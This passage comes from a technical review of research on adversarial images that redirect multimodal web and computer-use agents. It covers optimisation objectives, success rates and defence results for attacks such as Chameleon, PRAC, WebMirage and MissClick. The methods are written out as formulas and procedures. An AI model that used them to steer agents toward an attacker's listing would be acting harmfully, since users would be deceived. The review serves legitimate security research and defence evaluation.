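*AgentVigil* later reported similar results. The original text attack's success rate fell from 36% to 34% with a protective system prompt, to 27% with paraphrasing and to 30% with both. The paper's own attack texts, refined by automated search, succeeded 60% of the time without a defence but only 27% to 33% of the time with one. The paper suggests that their complexity made them easier to disrupt.

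*WARD* (2026) extends the comparison to newer agents and a different set of prompt-injection attacks. A system prompt lowered the average attack success rate only from 33.7% to 33.0% for a desktop agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and from 77.0% to 75.0% for a browser agent with Gemini 2.0 Pro. The effect varied widely by page. For the Claude agent, success rose from 32% to 42% on an Amazon page and fell from 17% to 6% on a BBC page. A separate guard model reduced average success much more. With GPT-4o as the guard, it fell to 13.6% for the Claude agent and 23.9% for the Gemini agent, and a specialised guard model brought both below 4%.

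The most effective defence in Wu and colleagues' study was a consistency check on the captions. The agent sent each image on the page separately to GPT-4o for a new caption, which replaced the existing description if the two contradicted each other. The captioner attack then almost never succeeded, because the attacker had computed the image to fool BLIP-2, and GPT-4o still described the photo correctly.

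The check needs one extra request per image, and 70% of the pages in the tests had more than ten images, so *AgentVigil* left it out of its re-tests. Li and colleagues tested a related defence, in which a small model screens every image for hidden prompts. It cut the success rate of their own attack on GPT-4o from 68% to 21% but slowed the agent considerably on pages with many images.

An attacker who knows about the check can also target it. GPT-4o captions each image separately for the check, just as it does in the self-captioning agent, where the CLIP attack corrupted 38% of captions. Wu and colleagues therefore put an upper bound of 38% on that attack's success against the check. The true rate may well be lower, since the attack succeeded against the self-captioning agent only 19% of the time. The bound covers only this attack, and a method that transferred better would raise it.

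*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a second check that is meant to be harder to corrupt. Verifiers compare the model's reading of a screenshot with the page's code or with a different model's reading. If they find signs of an attack, the agent halts and returns the record of the run to the user. The comparison between models relies on the observation that an image computed against one model seldom also fools a very different one. The paper calls this a best-effort defence without formal guarantees. The CLIP results are a reason for caution, because those images changed more than a third of the captions written by a model that the attackers could not inspect.

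All these checks on captions can also miss attacks that don't involve a caption. Han and colleagues compute their images to make the agent select the attacker's listing directly. With the consistency check in place, their attack still succeeded at 90.5% of decision points, compared with 91.9% without any defence. When there was no attack, the check lowered the agents' accuracy from 100% to 92.5%.

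## Experiments that change the screen around the image

A seller who computes an adversarial photo using one version of a shop page can't know how the page will look when an agent opens it. The photo may be in another row, among other products, and the agent may be working on a different request. Researchers faced a similar problem in 2017, when they argued over whether altered road signs could fool a self-driving car, which sees each sign from many distances and angles as it approaches.

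### The dispute over road signs

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) describes a test of attacks on images of stop signs. The researchers altered the images with three attack methods, printed them and photographed the prints from several distances. At each distance, they measured the share of altered images that no longer fooled the model. That share was high in most cases and rose with distance. A smaller experiment showed that the camera angle also mattered. The researchers concluded that such attacks work only in carefully chosen situations and may not be a concern in many real ones.

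OpenAI replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), conceding that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. A classifier labelled an altered photo of a tabby cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2%, or one pixel on a picture 500 pixels wide, restored the correct label. However, the post also presented images designed to withstand such changes, and these reliably fooled classifiers at many scales and perspectives.

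*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) sets out a general method for doing this, called Expectation over Transformation. The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations that the image may undergo, such as zooms, rotations and changes of lighting. With t as one transformation drawn from T, and the same budget as before, the objective becomes:

maximise E_{t∼T}[log p(z | t(x + δ))], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

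E stands for the average over T. In practice, the attacker draws some transformations at random at each step and averages their gradients.

Suppose raising one pixel value helps the target text by 3 units at the original size but hurts it by 2 units at each of two other zoom levels. An attacker who considers only the original size would raise the value, but one who averages over all three sizes would lower it, because the average effect is (3 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. The effects of changes that depend on exact pixel alignment tend to cancel out in the average, while the effects of changes that help under most conditions add up.

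The logarithm also makes the attack more robust. For example, one image might give the target text a probability of 90% at two zoom levels and 0.1% at the third, while another gives it 50% at all three. The first has the higher average probability, 60%, but its average log-probability is −2.37, compared with −0.69 for the second. The search therefore selects the second image, which works moderately well at every zoom level. However, the same small budget has to cover every condition, and the attack may still fail under conditions that the attacker left out of T.

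The method also works for solid objects if the attacker includes 3D rendering in the transformation. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the researchers 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from most angles.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised stop signs that another group had designed to fool a classifier in the physical world. A detector has to find the sign within a whole scene, whereas the other group had cropped each photo to the sign and resized it before passing it to a classifier. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping and resizing removed most of the variation in scale and angle that the attack was supposed to survive.

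Later attacks did fool detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a printed poster fooled YOLO in 72.5% of outdoor video frames, and stickers did so in 63.5%. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames in a laboratory, but only 40.2% outdoors. The sceptics were right about ordinary attacks, but attackers could overcome much of the weakness by planning for it. Even so, fooling a detector in many frames does not necessarily make a car run a stop sign. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports no such violations from five attacks that fooled the detector about 45% of the time.

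### Patches on new prompts and new screens

For a computer agent, the user's request, the rest of the screen and the labels that software draws on it are the counterparts of distance and angle. Aichberger and colleagues varied all three. Their agent used a public Llama model with 11 billion parameters in a Windows test environment. They placed the attack, which they call a malicious image patch, in either the desktop wallpaper or the picture of a social media post. The patch covered about a seventh of the screenshot, far more than a product thumbnail would, and the attack could change each pixel's color values by at most 25 on a scale of 0 to 255.

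An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer exactly matched a complete harmful program. The two programs used were 33 and 52 tokens long. The search for a patch continued until the model gave every token of the program a probability above 99%. With greedy decoding, this guarantees success under the conditions used in the search, since no other token can be more likely. With sampling, the small chance of error at each token adds up. If each of 52 tokens had a probability of exactly 99%, the model would produce the whole program correctly only 59% of the time.

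The researchers first computed four patches, one for each combination of program and location. They used a single prompt and a single screenshot for each patch, then changed either the prompt or the screenshot.

| What changes after the computation | Success with greedy decoding | Success with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| The user's prompt | 57% to 100% | 31% to 66% |
| The rest of the screen | 0% | 0% |

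The new screens were similar to the old ones. The desktop icons were in different places, and the social media site showed different posts below the altered one. All four patches stayed in the same position, but none of them worked on the new screens.

One likely reason is how much of the input changes. A new prompt replaces a sentence or two in roughly 4,000 to 5,200 tokens of text. A new screen changes both the picture around the patch and the list of clickable elements, which is part of that text. The study does not separate these two effects.

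Aichberger and colleagues then computed patches for 12 prompts and 12 screens at once. This follows the same approach as Expectation over Transformation, but varies prompts and screens instead of zooms and rotations. Each step used eight of the 144 prompt-screen combinations. On 12 new prompts paired with 12 new screens, all four patches succeeded every time with greedy decoding, and between 75% and 90% of the time with sampling.

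New screens still reduced the patches' success more than new prompts did. The least reliable of the four patches succeeded in 91% of sampled answers to new prompts on familiar screens, but in only 77% of answers to familiar prompts on new screens.

The more general patches took much more computation to make. A patch for one prompt and one screen needed up to 600 steps on the desktop and 3,000 on the social media site, while a general patch needed up to about 20,000 and 28,000. Each of those steps also covered eight combinations instead of one, so the total work rose roughly 270-fold on the desktop and 75-fold on the social media site. However, an attacker does this work only once per patch and can then use the patch against many people.

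In a further test, the researchers kept the same patches and model but replaced the screen parser, the software that draws numbered boxes around clickable elements and lists them as text. They also used new prompts and screens. Greedy success fell from 100% to 59% and 40% for the two desktop patches, and to 62% and 98% for the two social media patches. Sampled success was between 24% and 71%. Aichberger and colleagues regard this as successful transfer, and they had not used the new parser to compute any of the patches. But three of the four patches lost at least 38 percentage points in greedy success. When the researchers instead changed the model to one they had not used to compute the patches, success was zero.

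The method also requires that none of the parser's boxes overlap the patch, because an attacker can't alter pixels that the parser draws over. A clear stretch of wallpaper easily meets this condition. On a shop page, the product photo is often a link, so the parser may well draw a box across it.

### Chameleon and pages that rearrange themselves

On real websites, the altered image also moves. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025; final version 2026) illustrates this with two searches for "Apple" on the shopping site JD.com. The same product photo appeared in different places, surrounded by different products, banners and text.

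A proposed "dynamic-environment" threat model differs from the usual one mainly in that the attacker can't predict the image's position or its neighbours. The attacker does know the site's general layout, which seldom changes over short periods, and has white-box access to the agent's model.

Zhang and colleagues tested two earlier approaches under these conditions. In the first, the attacker computes the image without any page around it. In the second, which follows Aichberger and colleagues, the attacker uses 12 handmade screenshots per image. They compared both with their own attack, Chameleon, on 1,200 test screenshots for each of six shopping, social media and music sites. An attack succeeded only if the agent's answer exactly matched the attacker's command to open a particular web address.

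| Agent's model | Image computed alone | 12 handmade screenshots | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% |

The paper describes the earlier attacks' success as near zero, which slightly understates a rate of 11%, or one answer in nine. That rate is still far below what Aichberger and colleagues had measured with a patch that stayed in place. Movement may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies used different models, sites and target commands.

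Chameleon differs from the earlier attacks in two ways, the first of which is that it generates simulated pages. A language model turns the code of a live site into a template by replacing the products, prices and posts with placeholders. The researchers display the template, check it for leftover content or a damaged layout, and send it back for correction until those problems are gone. They also collect an average of more than 5,000 real items per site. Software can then fill the template with random items, place the altered image among them and produce as many screenshots as the attack needs. Another model writes a plausible user request for each screenshot, and the researchers include up to ten random past actions.

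The second difference concerns attention. When a language model writes a token, it gives a numerical weight to each earlier part of its input, including each small region of the screenshot. These attention weights control how much information the model draws from each part. Zhang and colleagues noticed that attacks tended to fail when the weights were spread over the page rather than concentrated on the altered image. They therefore added a second term to the loss that the attacker minimises:

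L = L_text + 0.3 × (A_out / A_in)

L_text measures how far the model is from giving the target answer. A_in is the average attention weight on regions inside the altered image, and A_out is the average on the rest of the screenshot. The ratio A_out/A_in is 1 when the model attends equally to both, and 0.25 when it attends four times as strongly to the altered image.

The researchers removed one part at a time to measure what each contributes. They replaced the simulated pages with 100 screenshots they had collected by hand.

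| Version of the attack | OS-Atlas-Base-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.6% | 50.1% |
| Without simulated pages | 16.7% | 34.0% |
| Without the attention term | 28.0% | 42.6% |

The variety of pages mattered more than the attention term on both OS-Atlas and LLaVA. Removing the simulated pages lowered the attack's success rate by about 16 percentage points on each model, while removing the attention term lowered it by 4.6 points on OS-Atlas and 7.5 on LLaVA. Even the complete attack left most answers unchanged on three of the four models, with a perturbation budget of 32 steps out of 255, twice what Wu and colleagues allowed. Success rates also varied widely by site, from 8% for UI-TARS on QQ Music to 77% for LLaVA on NetEase Cloud Music.

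One of the three defences Zhang and colleagues tried, an instruction to follow only the user's request, had almost no effect. It lowered the attack success rate against LLaVA on the social media site RedNote from 60.8% to 60.2%. Another, a separate language model that checked each action against the request, did somewhat better. It lowered the rate against OS-Atlas on NetEase from 43.8% to 36.4%, but it also blocked some harmless actions and delayed every step.

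Random noise was the most effective defence. If the website adds up to 8 steps of noise to every pixel value of an uploaded image, the attack's success rate on RedNote falls to 11.8% for LLaVA and 1.1% for OS-Atlas. The noise visibly degrades the pictures, which many sites would not accept. The test also favours the defender, because the attacker had not prepared for noise. An attacker who expects noise can include it in the average that Expectation over Transformation optimises.

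### PRAC and the attention on one product

A seller who wants the agent to click on a listing faces a further difficulty. In an agent that clicks by coordinates, the correct answer depends on where the listing appears, so there is no fixed target text. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, avoid the problem by dropping the target text from the objective. Their attack, PRAC, only tries to concentrate the model's attention on the seller's photo:

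maximise E_{n,d}[log(Ψ(P) / Ψ(V))], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value i

Here the pixel values run from 0 to 1, n is the position of the photo, and d is the set of rival products. Ψ(P) is the total attention on the seller's photo, and Ψ(V) is the total attention on the whole screenshot. The researchers measure both by giving the model a sample of the reasoning it would write if it recommended the product, and recording the attention weights as the model processes those words. They average the logarithm over the words that depend most on the image and over the parts of the model that draw on it. As in the zoom example, the logarithm gives a higher score to an image that works broadly than to one that works very well in a few places.

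The search starts with 500 steps at a single position in a row of five products, because the full problem is hard to solve from scratch. Each of the next 2,500 steps covers all five positions, and the search replaces one rival product every 50 steps. The researchers then choose among the best candidates by testing them beside products not used in the search.

One experiment tested 40 altered fashion photos on a mock shop. Each photo covered 6.7% of the page and appeared in 25 arrangements, five at each position. All the products on a page belonged to the category the user wanted, and the page showed no prices, so any choice was acceptable and a random choice would land on the product with the altered photo 20% of the time. The table gives the results for a prompt that asked the model to reason before acting. The last column shows an attack that uses the sample reasoning as its target text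 and averages over positions and rival products in the same way as PRAC.

| Agent's model | Unaltered photo | PRAC | Attack with a target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.5% | 93.3% | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 21.9% | 82.5% | 62.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.2% | 97.7% | 78.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 21.6% | 75.4% | 59.4% |

Across all the prompts in the study, including some that asked for an action without any reasoning, PRAC averaged 83.7% and the target-text attack averaged 61.1%. Visibly writing "Choose this product" on the photo achieved only 35.5%.

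Without averaging over positions, the target-text attack's success rate fell by about 80%, because an image computed for one position didn't work at the others. Seip and Hein normally kept the record of the agent's earlier steps to the shop in the model's input while they computed the image. In a smaller test on Qwen3-VL, leaving out this record lowered PRAC's success rate from 98.6% to 80.7%, and from 86.0% to 60.0% when the model gave only an action.

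Measurements during the tests support the idea behind the attack. On average, the attack raised the altered photo's share of the attention on the screenshot from 6.4%, which was close to its share of the page's area, to 21.2%. Models tended to choose the listing with the most attention even when no photo was altered, and PRAC strengthened this tendency in all four models.

Seip and Hein also tested a version of Chameleon, which averaged only 31.1%. It had a quarter of the original's budget and no simulated pages, so this is not a fair test of the original attack. They attribute the poor result to replacing the position and all the rivals at every step, which they argue left the search without a consistent direction. The formula for Expectation over Transformation does not specify how an attacker should sample the conditions, and changing the sample rapidly may be a poor choice when the budget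 is small.

The mock shop made the seller's task easier because the agent had little reason to prefer any product. Seip and Hein therefore built a second site for booking accommodation, with eight listings that showed a price, a rating and a room type. PRAC's average success there was 50.5%, compared with 11.2% for unaltered photos. It reached 89.4% on Qwen3-VL but only 25.5% on GLM-4.6V. The extra information may have lowered the average, but the photos were also smaller and could appear in more positions.

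Image compression had much the same effect as the tiny zoom in OpenAI's example. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut PRAC's success on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, about the rate for an unaltered photo. When the researchers included an approximation of JPEG compression in the search, success recovered to 53.3%. On the other three models, the same adjustment raised success from 19–28% to 32–45%. Compression therefore still helps against an attacker who expects it, but much less than the first result suggests.

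Prompts offered less protection. Telling the model to put the user's wishes above anything in an image lowered the attack success rate by at most 7.5 percentage points. Asking the model to reconsider its choice cut the rate to 66.6% on Qwen3-VL but made almost no difference on GLM-4.6V.

### One answer to one screenshot

In all three studies, most results come from the model's answer to a single screenshot. In smaller experiments, Aichberger and colleagues also tested patches that appeared after the agent had taken several steps, and Zhang and colleagues ran a task from start to finish in a sandbox. The main tests begin with the altered image already on the screen, as in the study by Wu and colleagues. The social media patch, for example, is always in the first post.

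Zhang and colleagues may understate the danger, because they count an answer as a failure if it contains an extra space or adds "www" to the address, even if the browser would open the same site. They may also overstate it, because their test pages show new products but use the same templates as the pages used to compute the attack. A redesign of the site could weaken the attack, which these tests can't detect.

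Seip and Hein count the seller's product as chosen if the model names it in its reasoning or clicks within its area, provided no other product matches the answer equally well. The test ends before the agent opens the listing, selects a size or pays.

Some agents had not made a choice when the test ended, and Seip and Hein left those runs out of their success rates. This makes little difference for most models, but EvoCUA often scrolled down to look at more products. With prompts that asked for reasoning and listed the available actions, 30% of its runs with an altered photo and 38% of its runs with unaltered photos ended with no clear choice. Depending on what the agent would have chosen in those runs, its reported success rate of 70.6% under attack could be from 51.0% to 81.0%, and the rate of 21.3% for unaltered photos could be from 12.5% to 50.9%. The agent might also have scrolled the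 altered photo off the screen before choosing.

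## Experiments that follow the model's answer to the executed click

Once the model has answered, the agent's software still has to turn the answer into a click, and this can go wrong even without an attacker. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent that at first placed every click at three quarters of the intended coordinates. The service that ran the model had shrunk each screenshot from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to about 1,440 by 810. The model gave positions on the smaller image, and the agent's software used them almost unchanged on the full-size page. Correcting the conversion and some other faults raised the number of successes on a set of 24 tasks from 8 to 20. The software also never pressed Enter after typing, although the model's prompt described it as doing so.

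Faults like these would spoil an attack just as easily. An altered photo may make the model choose the seller's jet ski, but the seller gains nothing if the click lands on empty space. However, an attacker who knows the agent's software can plan for how it handles the model's answer, and two research groups have built attacks this way.

### Labels that change from page to page

A product's candidate label depends on the page as the agent currently sees it, so the label can change between visits. Suppose the seller's jet ski has label 3 when the attacker computes the image. The site may then reorder its results before an agent opens the page, giving the seller's jet ski label 5 and a rival's label 3. An image that reliably produces the answer "click 3" would now make the agent click the rival's listing. If the seller's listing is equally likely to have any of four labels, an image that always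 produces the same one of those labels will open the right listing on only a quarter of pages.

Agents make the same mistake in ordinary use. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly edits an agent's prompt to improve its results. On a test site for software projects, the system added a warning that element labels change at every step and that the agent must never reuse one from its earlier reasoning.

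WebMirage, an attack by Han and colleagues (a different Han from WebFovea's author), rebuilds the labels while it searches for an image. The researchers first identify the positions on a page where the attacker's image could appear. These hold the same kind of item at about the same size, like the cells of a product grid. At each step of the search, software places the altered image in one of these positions, fills the others with ordinary images, and creates the list of labels that the agent would receive for that page. The target answer is then whichever label the attacker's listing received.

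Like Expectation over Transformation, this method averages over many conditions, but its target text changes with the page, so pushing the model towards one fixed label doesn't help. The image has to make the model choose the listing, wherever it is, and output the listing's current label.

### Words that never reach the browser

The action parser causes a second mismatch because it keeps little of the model's answer. In an example from SeeAct, one of the agents in the study, the model writes that the user wants a carpet, states its next action, and names an element, an action type and a position on the screen. The parser keeps only the element's letter, the action type and any text to be entered.

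An attack fitted to the full answer gives every token the same weight. The full target answers in the study averaged 88 tokens, so a one-token label made up only about 1% of the loss. The search could lower the loss substantially by getting the model to phrase its reasoning as the attacker wanted, even if the model still chose another product.

Han and colleagues therefore use automated program analysis to trace which parts of the answer reach the browser, and they leave all other tokens out of the loss. This cuts the average target to 9.5 tokens. In simplified notation, the complete objective is:

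maximise E_{k,z}[(1/|A|) Σ_{j∈A} log p(yⱼ | y_{<j}, x_{k,z}, q_k)], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 16/255 for every pixel value i

Here k is the position of the altered image, z is the set of neighbouring images, and x_{k,z} is the resulting screenshot. The prompt q_k contains the rebuilt labels, y is the target answer for that page, and A is the set of tokens in y that reach the browser.

The term y_{<j} stands for the earlier words of the target answer. As in MissClick, the model receives these words during the search but must write them itself in a real run. The model could still write an argument for another product and then choose that product, even though the argument is not part of the loss.

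Seip and Hein provide independent evidence that the choice of words matters. In a test with 12 photos on Qwen3-VL, PRAC's success rate was 98.6% when it measured attention for only the most image-dependent words of the sample reasoning, and 86.0% when it measured attention for every word. They compared PRAC with a target-text attack, whose success rate on the same model fell from 60.2% to 32.5% when the agent stated an action without reasoning first. On the other three models, the target-text attack's success rate fell by less than ten percentage points or rose slightly.

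### WebMirage's results

Han and colleagues tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks with four agent configurations and six open models, which they could inspect fully while computing the attack images. SeeAct and WebVoyager worked on 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services. The researchers replaced one picture locally in the browser while the agent used the real site, so they uploaded nothing to it. The other two configurations were versions of the VisualWebArena agent, one with a text list of elements and one with numbered boxes, and both ran on VisualWebArena's self-hosted shop.

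The table gives step success, which here means that the browser clicked on the attacker's listing.

| Agent | Instructions added to the listing's text | Image attack adapted from Wu and colleagues | Adapted Chameleon | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 5.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, text list | 9.6% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
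| VisualWebArena, numbered boxes | 4.8% | 9.3% | 16.6% | 95.8% |

WebMirage averaged 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon, the strongest earlier attack. When the attacker's listing was visible but irrelevant to the request, agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. The image therefore works mainly when the user wants that kind of product, which also makes the manipulation harder to notice.

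These results come from page arrangements that the search had already used, although the user requests and the records of earlier steps were new. With new arrangements, WebMirage's success against SeeAct fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points on the shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points on the home-services site. With the site types weighted as in the main test, its average falls from 90% to about 86%. Chameleon's average falls from about 17% to 7%.

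A smaller test separated the effect of position from that of the neighbouring items. It used 420 shopping tasks in which exactly four products suited the user. With the altered image in a fixed position, the attack's success rate fell from 97.4% with one unfamiliar neighbour to 91.4% with three. With the neighbours fixed, it fell from 96.8% with no shift in position to 85.6% at the largest shift tested. When both varied, it was 80.0% at the largest shift. Changing the position therefore still reduced success more than changing the neighbours, even though the search had covered every position.

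In another test, a language model wrote 30 new versions of each task's request, and the attack's average success fell only slightly, from 94.1% to 89.8%. Changing the perturbation budget had a larger effect. On the shopping tasks, halving it from 16 to 8 steps lowered success from 93.8% to 73.2%, and doubling it to 32 raised success to 98.9%.

The attack did worst on the home-services site, where it succeeded against SeeAct 74% of the time on average, compared with 94% for shopping. The site's small thumbnails are a plausible reason, given the size test described earlier, but its users also tend to ask for things a photo can't show, such as a babysitter's experience. The study doesn't separate the two effects.

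### What explains the gap

To find out how much the shorter target contributes, Han and colleagues ran WebMirage with the loss on the full answer and changed nothing else.

| Agent | Loss on the full answer | Loss on the tokens that reach the browser |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 74.5% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 63.5% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, text list | 70.8% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, numbered boxes | 72.6% | 95.8% |
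| Average | 70.4% | 91.9% |

The search also settled faster with the shorter target, taking an average of 441 rounds, while the full-answer version had not settled by the researchers' limit of 1,500. Some of the 21-point gain might therefore disappear if the attacker had more computing time.

Even with the full answer as its target, WebMirage succeeded four times as often as Chameleon. The shorter target accounts for less than a third of the total 74-point gap. The rest must come from other differences, such as the rebuilt labels, how the search recomposes pages, and how the researchers set up the older attacks. No test removes only the rebuilt labels, so their share is unknown.

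Han and colleagues say Chameleon does poorly even on familiar pages because its search has difficulty fitting a full answer. That can't be the whole explanation, since their own attack had the same difficulty and still reached 70.4%.

The way Han and colleagues adapted Chameleon probably affected their result a great deal. Zhang and colleagues designed Chameleon to make an agent open a particular web address, and the command for that is the same on every page. Han and colleagues replaced that command with one to click on a fixed label, which is correct only on pages where the seller's listing has that label. Their result is good evidence that a fixed target is a poor way to promote one listing among several, but much weaker evidence about how well Chameleon does what it was designed for.

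Both studies used LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-7B, which allows a rough comparison on new page arrangements.

| Model | Chameleon in its own study, average over six sites | Chameleon as adapted for the WebMirage study, range over four types of site |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.1% | 1.9% to 10.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16.6% | 4.8% to 12.5% |

Chameleon had twice the perturbation budget in its own study, but the model had to reproduce a whole web address exactly, and opening an unrelated site is further from the user's request than choosing a rival product. These differences rule out a precise ranking, but a 17% success rate understates what the original attack can do on LLaVA. The 31.1% that Seip and Hein measured with their own adaptation is not directly comparable either, because the agent in their shop chose the same products 20.7% of the time without an attack.

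Han and colleagues calculated the 91.9% rate using only tasks that the agent completed without an attack. The rate therefore leaves out attempts in which the agent would have failed anyway, which are common on live websites. WebFovea, using Claude Opus 4.6, took second place in a competition on live sites with a score of only 57 out of 100. WebMirage could therefore divert less than 91.9% of all shopping attempts, even if every agent sees the image.

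### Countermeasures and their cost

Han and colleagues also measured how well the agents worked under each defence without an attack. This clean accuracy starts at 100% because the test set contains only tasks that the agents had completed.

| Countermeasure | Clean accuracy | Attack's step success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
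| Random noise of up to 8 steps | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise of up to 16 steps | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| WebSentinel, a detector of instructions hidden in page text | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| WebGuard, a check on the risk of each proposed action | 100% | 91.9% |

WebSentinel and WebGuard check for signs that this attack doesn't produce. The page contains no hidden instructions, and a click on a product is a normal action for a shopping agent. Blur did the least harm of the image treatments, with no loss of accuracy, but the attack still succeeded over 80% of the time. Strong noise halved the attack's success rate but caused over 40% of the ordinary tasks to fail.

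Image treatments worked much better against other attacks. Noise of up to 8 steps removed most of Chameleon's success against LLaVA on one site, and JPEG compression at the same quality made PRAC almost useless on Qwen3-VL. Chameleon may be easier to disrupt because a single wrong character in a web address counts as a failure, while WebMirage needs only a short label. This doesn't explain the difference from PRAC, which, like WebMirage, promotes one product among several. The studies used different models and pages, so a site owner can't assume that a treatment that stops one attack will stop another.

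The researchers then designed a defence against WebMirage. At every step, the agent's software replaced ordinary labels such as "A" with random six-character strings such as "D7F3C9". In 630 shopping tasks with SeeAct, this reduced the attack's average success from 93.8% to 11.7%, but also clean accuracy from 100% to 15.9%. With one model, MiniCPM-o, accuracy and attack success were both about 5%. The models could hardly use the new labels at all, so the test doesn't show whether random labels would protect an agent that could use them.

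All the models in the study are fairly small, with 4 to 34 billion parameters in the versions used on public sites. A stronger model could probably copy six characters without trouble. Han and colleagues suggest training models to use random labels but leave open whether the protection would still work after such training. Shuffling the ordinary letters instead would probably help less, because WebMirage's search already covers pages where the labels have moved.

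### Clicks written digit by digit

WebMirage covers only agents that choose from a list of elements. Agents that click by coordinates depend on grounding, the ability to find the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025) tests grounding models against an attacker who can alter the whole screenshot, changing each pixel value by up to 16 steps. The tested models included OS-Atlas and UGround, each with about 7 billion parameters.

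Disrupting a click was much easier than redirecting it. To disrupt clicks, the researchers moved the model's internal representation of the screenshot as far as possible from the original, which spoiled 59% of OS-Atlas's correct clicks and 41% of UGround's. Redirecting the click to a chosen spot succeeded in only 0.4% of cases for OS-Atlas and 9.9% for UGround. These figures are for high-resolution screenshots. When the researchers shrank the screenshots to about 200,000 pixels, redirection rose to 3.7% for OS-Atlas and 23.3% for UGround. SeeClick, an older model they tested only at that size, clicked on the chosen spot 76.3% of the time.

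In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao argue that such attacks don't account for place value. OS-Atlas and UGround write coordinates from 0 to 1,000 one digit at a time. Changing the first digit of 950 by one moves the click 100 units, or a tenth of the screen, while changing the last digit by one moves it a single unit. A loss that treats the digits as ordinary text weights both errors equally.

MissClick has separate objectives for disruption and redirection. For disruption, it replaces each digit with its average value under the model's probabilities and combines the averages according to their place values:

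d̃ⱼ = Σᵥ v · pⱼ(v), for v = 0 to 9

c̃ = 100 · d̃₁ + 10 · d̃₂ + d̃₃

The result c̃ is a "soft" coordinate that changes smoothly as the attacker alters the pixels. The search maximises the squared distance between c̃ and the centre of the correct element. It doesn't matter which digits the model writes, as long as the click misses. OS-Atlas writes the corners of a box, so its click is the centre of that box.

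For redirection, the digits do matter, and an average can mislead. In the example given earlier, the average was 5, as the attacker wanted, but the likeliest digit was 1. If this is the first of three digits, the click lands about 400 units from its target, which is 40% of the screen's width. MissClick therefore raises the probability of each target digit directly and weights the digits by place value. For a single coordinate with target digits t₁, t₂ and t₃, the objective is:

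maximise [100 · log p₁(t₁) + 10 · log p₂(t₂) + log p₃(t₃)] / 111

The first digit receives about 90% of the weight. Ran and Zhao compared four objectives, keeping all other conditions equal and using only tasks that the model got right on the unaltered screenshot.

| What the attack optimises | Disruption: OS-Atlas | Disruption: UGround | Redirection: OS-Atlas | Redirection: UGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
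| The full answer text | 37.9% | 27.1% | 13.1% | 15.6% |
| The distance of the soft click | 75.1% | 72.9% | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| The digits, with equal weights | 43.9% | 27.0% | 35.2% | 50.7% |
| The digits, weighted by place value | 62.7% | 53.9% | 44.9% | 62.7% |

The best objective for disruption is one of the worst for redirection, as the example with the digit 5 would suggest. Every answer that MissClick produced contained valid coordinates, so the disruption figures reflect misplaced clicks rather than answers the parser couldn't read.

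This comparison with earlier work is sounder than the one in the WebMirage study. Ran and Zhao also re-ran the disruption attack from Zhao and colleagues and obtained 58.5% and 42.2%, close to the original 59% and 41%. The redirection results are harder to compare because Zhao and colleagues aimed at a spot covering 0.04% of the screen, while the typical target in MissClick was a real button or link about 20 times as large. Part of the rise from 0.4% to 44.9% on OS-Atlas therefore comes from easier targets.

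Ran and Zhao also measured how often the attack's progress carried over into the final answer. During the search, the model is given the correct earlier digits, and OS-Atlas's most likely first digit matched the target 96% of the time. When the model wrote the whole answer itself, the match rate fell to 58%. For UGround, the rates were 90% and 77%. OS-Atlas has to write four numbers and UGround only two, so OS-Atlas has more chances to deviate from the attacker's target.

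MissClick tests a narrower part of the problem than WebMirage does. The attacker alters the whole screenshot, which a seller with one product photo can't do, and the attack is tested on the same screenshot and request used to find the alteration. The researchers compare the click's position with the boundaries of the page's elements instead of executing it in a live browser. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut redirection to below 5% on both models and disruption to below 20%, while accuracy on unaltered screenshots fell by at most five percentage points. Ran and Zhao didn't test an attacker who prepares for compression.

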